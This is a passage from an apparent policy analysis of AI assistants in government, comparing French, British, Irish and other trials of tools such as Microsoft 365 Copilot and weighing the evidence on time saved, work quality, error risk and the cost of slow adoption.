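The French records match what staff told Public First about tools and rules. Before December 2025 there was no common assistant, most of the smallest municipalities had no AI projects, and the state had no policy on commercial tools. Some of the French respondents who were unsure about the rules may have been unsure because their workplace had no clear ones.

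The inspectors' analysis of jobs also makes French doubts about AI look more reasonable. They applied task ratings from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, to the French public service. About 20% of officials worked in occupations exposed to AI, such as secretaries and accountants. Another 23% had low exposure, and 47% did jobs in which most tasks were relatively unexposed, including teachers, police officers and care assistants. The inspectors couldn't classify the rest.

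About 75% of the index's French respondents thought AI could help with little or none of their work, close to the 70% of French officials whom the ILO ratings place in the two less exposed groups. The match is weaker than it looks because most of the index's respondents work in offices, where exposure should be higher. The ratings may also be too cautious. They class most teachers as unexposed because of the time they spend with pupils, although AI can help with marking and lesson plans.

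The records aren't enough to show how France compares with Germany and the UK. On enablement, Germany scored one point lower than France, and the UK scored five points higher than France. Most of the German respondents worked outside the federal government, which may explain why the federal platform didn't lift Germany's score above France's. The UK's higher score fits the wider spread of its shared tools, but there are no published user counts for Kipitz or Humphrey to allow a proper comparison.

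About 20,000 people use Singapore's government assistant, Pair, each week, according to IGAS. That is roughly 13% of a public sector workforce of 150,000. France's common assistant was open to 0.4% of state employees during its trial. Other French staff had their own ministry's assistant, so the difference in access is smaller than the gap between these two figures. But Singapore leads France by only eight points on enablement, and the index may understate Singapore's lead in giving staff a shared tool.

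## Trials of AI tools in government offices

A low score on the index is bad for the public only if AI helps public servants do their jobs better. Trials in Britain and Ireland suggest that AI assistants speed up writing and summarising, but hardly anyone has measured whether the public gets faster or better service as a result. Most of the evidence is also about tools from 2024, which were much weaker than today's.

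### The cross-government trial of Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. From 30 September to 31 December 2024, twelve British government organisations gave it to 20,000 staff. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 days a year, and 82% wouldn't want to go back to working without it.

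The 26-minute figure comes from users' own estimates. In a survey near the end of the trial, they chose from a list of time bands, from less than five minutes a day to more than an hour. The Government Digital Service used the midpoint of each band and counted "more than an hour" as 60 minutes.

Only 7,115 of the 20,000 answered, and they were probably the keener users. Just 2% of them hadn't used Copilot at all, whereas about 20% of licence holders hadn't touched it in the previous 30 days. If everyone who didn't answer saved nothing, the average would be

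$$26 \times \frac{7{,}115}{20{,}000} \approx 9 \text{ minutes a day}$$

The true average is probably between 9 and 26 minutes, provided people can judge how long a task would have taken without Copilot.

### The trade department's evaluation

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the twelve organisations, evaluated its own 1,000 licences separately. Markson, in *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*, summed up the result as reported time savings "but no evidence of productivity benefits". That is accurate, but the department's report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), explains that productivity gains weren't a key aim, so the evaluators collected little data on them. They consulted six colleagues without Copilot, who hadn't noticed any improvement, but six people are too few to settle the question.

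The two reports have consistent findings on time saved. The department asked licence holders to keep a diary for a week, noting how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The evaluators then counted the time spent on a task as a loss if the person hadn't used the result or had done the task only because Copilot was available. After this adjustment, using Copilot to draft a document still saved 1.3 hours on average. Using it to generate an image went from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of half an hour.

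The department didn't publish a daily total, but its figures allow an estimate. Multiplying the average saving for each kind of task by the number of such tasks gives about 610 hours across 300 diaries. Over a five-day week, that is

$$\frac{610}{300 \times 5} \approx 0.41 \text{ hours, or about 24 minutes a day}$$

The adjustment may be too harsh, because some of the extra tasks could have been worth doing. But the diaries share the survey's main weakness. Only about a third of licence holders returned a diary, and 82% of those who did had volunteered for Copilot rather than receiving it at random. Microsoft's usage records show that only 30% of licence holders used Copilot on an average working day.

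### A trial with a comparison group

In January 2026, the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs Britain's benefits system, published a more ambitious evaluation, *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*. It compares 1,716 Copilot users with 2,535 staff who didn't have a licence. All the users worked in central offices, so the results don't cover Jobcentre staff. The evaluators asked both groups how much time they spent on eight routine tasks, and they estimate that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day.

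This figure is less solid than the use of a comparison group suggests. The department gave out licences on a first-come, first-served basis, often through managers or nominations by colleagues, so users were much keener on AI from the start than the comparison group. The estimated saving was 10 to 12 minutes before the evaluators adjusted for interest in AI, and 19 minutes after. They explain that keen people spend longer on these tasks anyway, which hides part of Copilot's effect. That may be right, but they measured interest after people had used the tool, so those who came to like Copilot may have overstated their earlier interest.

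The 19 minutes also seems to be an average saving per task rather than a daily total. The estimated savings for the eight tasks average 19 minutes, ranging from 9 for meeting notes to 26 for searching for information. By these estimates, somebody who did all eight tasks would save 155 minutes a day, more than a third of a normal working day, yet only 30% of users said that Copilot saved them more than an hour. The department also found a saving of 19 minutes a day on scheduling meetings, while the trade department's diaries showed that this task took longer with Copilot. So the comparison probably picked up other differences between the two groups, such as how they estimate their time.

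The same evaluation found that users were more satisfied with their jobs than non-users, by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale after adjustment. Users also rated the quality of their own work 0.49 points higher, but nobody else rated that work.

### A randomised experiment

The best evidence on quality comes from Ireland's central bank. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 143 of its staff, about 7% of the workforce. Each person chose between a task on documents and a task on data, and did a short test without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned some of them to do the main task with a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Because the assignment was random, enthusiasm for AI can't explain the results the way it can in the British trials.

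In the documents task, staff answered questions about an insurance company's report. Those with AI finished in 33 minutes on average, against 50 for the others, and scored 17% higher for quality. The graders didn't know who had used AI. After adjusting for people's backgrounds and their scores on the first test, the gain in quality was about 12%. AI helped most when the answer was in one part of the report, and staff using it did worse on questions that required gathering information from across the report.

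AI made the work worse in the data task. Staff without it scored 36.5 out of 40, and those with it scored 32.3. Fitzpatrick and colleagues describe this as a 12% fall in quality, but the AI users also lost more than twice as many points (7.7 compared with 3.5).

The British trade department watched eleven people do set tasks with and without Copilot. The results for summaries and data analysis followed a similar pattern to the Irish ones, though eleven people are far too few for reliable averages.

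| Task | Trial | Time with AI | Time without AI | Score with AI | Score without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions on a report | Ireland | 33 min | 50 min | 2.21 | 1.89 |
| Summarising reports | Britain | 13 min | 42 min | 4 out of 5 | 2.5 out of 5 |
| Writing emails | Britain | 7.5 min | 7.7 min | 4.3 out of 5 | 4 out of 5 |
| Making slides | Britain | 11 min | 19 min | 1.5 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |
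| Analysing data | Ireland | No clear difference | No clear difference | 32.3 out of 40 | 36.5 out of 40 |
| Analysing data | Britain | 25 min | 21 min | 1.5 out of 5 | 2.7 out of 5 |

(The British scores are for accuracy.)

These results cast doubt on Public First's treatment of "advanced" use in the index, at least for the tools of the time. Public First treats going beyond drafting to technical work as a good sign, and the UK did badly on this. But British public servants who kept to drafting and summarising were using AI where the trials found the clearest benefits. Newer models are much better at analysing data, so this conclusion may already be out of date.

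### From saved minutes to better service

If 50 caseworkers in a benefits office each save 26 minutes a day, together they save almost 22 hours, roughly the work of three full-time staff. But that time is spread across 50 people, so the office will decide more cases only if each caseworker uses the spare minutes to handle about 6% more, and only if nothing else holds the cases up. If every file then waits a month for a medical report, writing letters faster makes no difference to the applicant.

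None of the British evaluations followed the saved time that far. The Government Digital Service couldn't tell how people spent it. In the Department for Work and Pensions' survey, 89% of the users who were asked said they had spent it on other work tasks, and about 60% had used it to improve their work or to plan ahead. These are sensible uses, but their effects would be hard to see in a department's results, and the department didn't check for them there.

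In the trade publication Verdict, the analyst Gavin Sneddon argues that saved time becomes a financial saving only when the employer cuts staff. That is true of budgets, but an office with a backlog can benefit from the extra capacity without cutting staff. The British government has claimed both kinds of benefit. In the press release *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, it presented the Copilot trial as part of a push to save £45 billion.

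In early 2026 a House of Commons committee complained to the Cabinet Office that the UK government's digital plan was "short on detail" about how and when its projects would raise productivity. The National Audit Office's *Effective government workforce planning is key* advises departments to plan how AI will change their staffing levels, roles and skills if they want the efficiency gains. Without a plan for using the minutes saved, a department will probably never notice them, even if they add up to three posts.

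### The French results

The French inspectorates collected two results that concern the public directly. The first comes from Services publics +, a programme that lets people comment on their dealings with public offices. Since late 2023, an AI tool has suggested wording for officials' replies, which they can edit before sending. IGAS, citing DITP, reports that the average reply time fell from 19 days to three. With AI, 68% of people found the reply useful, compared with 57% without it.

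Writing a reply takes minutes, so nearly all of those 19 days must have been waiting time. A small gain in speed can shorten a queue a lot. Suppose 100 comments arrive each day, staff answer 100, and 1,900 are waiting, so a new comment waits 19 days. If AI lets staff answer 110 a day, the backlog shrinks by ten a day. After 160 working days, 300 are left, and a new comment waits about three days.

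AI could have caused the whole improvement by making staff just 10% faster, but so could a few extra staff, a new deadline or a fall in the number of comments. To tell these causes apart, one would need to know the staffing and the number of comments before and after. The 11-point gain in usefulness could also have another cause. If officials chose when to use the tool, they may have used it for simple comments, which are easier to answer well. These results are also only about answering comments, so they don't show whether AI would speed up decisions on benefit claims.

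The second result comes from Plaisir, a town near Paris, where a chatbot handles simple questions about things like opening hours. The share of calls missed fell to 8%, from 55% according to the IGAS report's summary or 65% according to its main text. Some of this fall is automatic, because a call the chatbot answers no longer counts as missed, even if the caller hangs up without getting an answer. The share of callers who got what they needed would be a better measure. The chatbot may well have improved that too, since a caller who reaches nobody gets no help.

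A third French case shows more clearly how staff can use the time they save to provide more service. A public body in Haute-Savoie checks 30,000 to 40,000 staffing decisions a year for local authorities. It introduced AI to do the first round of this repetitive work, which freed 20% of the team's working time. The team now spends that time advising the authorities.

Most of the other French figures are rougher. The national health insurance fund estimates a gain of 5% for its programmers, while the government's procurement department reports savings of over 60% on some tasks. In Germany, 64% of users of the federal Kipitz platform think it saves a lot of time on repetitive work. Many of these numbers come from the organisations that run the tools, and IGAS writes that French administrations rarely measure productivity gains from AI. The OECD's *Generative AI experimentation in government*,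 which reviews official guidelines in 14 countries, also finds that few governments systematically measure what AI does for them.

### The cost of mistakes

According to IGAS, failures of AI systems abroad have led to lawsuits against governments and a loss of trust. Office assistants do less visible harm through mistakes that nobody catches. In the trade department's trial, 22% of diary keepers had noticed Copilot presenting false information as fact, 43% hadn't, and most of the rest were unsure or didn't answer. Some users admitted they didn't check every result, especially if they weren't going to share it. The evaluators couldn't count the errors that users missed or assess the harm they did. In the Irish data task, where the researchers knew the right answers, staff left the extra mistakes in the work they handed in.

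Checking reduces this risk but uses up some of the saved time. A few users in the benefits department said that checking took up all the time they had saved.

### Is low use a loss?

The first argument against waiting is that an AI tool needs to save little time to cover its price. Information Age's *Treasury releases Microsoft Copilot trial results* describes a 14-week trial with 218 staff at the Australian Treasury. Staff used Copilot less than expected, and many were disappointed, but the evaluators calculated that it would pay for itself if it saved a mid-level official about 13 minutes a week. The most pessimistic reading of the British survey is a saving of 9 minutes a day, or 45 minutes over a five-day week, which is more than three times that amount.

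Waiting also delays learning. In the cross-government trial, the professions and departments most familiar with AI saved the most time. A government that waits for complete evidence will start with inexperienced staff, and the tools it studied will be out of date. On this view, the Irish experiment is enough to justify giving officials a secure AI assistant for working with documents.

A cautious official could reply that the Australian calculation assumes the saved minutes are worth what staff are paid for them, which nobody has shown. Licences are also only part of the cost, and IGAS warns that AI projects usually cost more than planned. The tools keep improving, so an office that waited from 2024 to 2026 avoided paying for data analysis that was worse than its own staff's, and it can now learn from the mistakes of offices that started earlier.

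Each argument is sound for different kinds of work. For summarising and drafting, the evidence of benefits is strong enough and the risks are small enough that avoiding AI probably wastes time. For analysing data, caution was justified with the tools in these trials. For decisions about people's money or rights, a serious mistake could do far more harm than a few months' delay.

The loss from low use of assistants is probably modest, though. IGAS puts 1.13 million French officials in occupations exposed to AI. In the index, AI use in France was 19 points below the ten-country average. Suppose that France closed this gap among those officials, and that each new user saved ten minutes of a seven-hour day. The time saved would equal the work of

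$$1{,}130{,}000 \times 0.19 \times \frac{10}{420} \approx 5{,}100 \text{ full-time staff}$$

That is about 0.1% of France's public officials. A saving of 26 minutes would make it about 0.2%. Newer tools may save more, and so may projects like the one in Haute-Savoie, where managers changed how the work was done. But such projects depend more on employers than on individual enthusiasm. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) reports that 65% of surveyed public sector workers in the EU use generative AI, while only 19% say their organisation has adopted AI.
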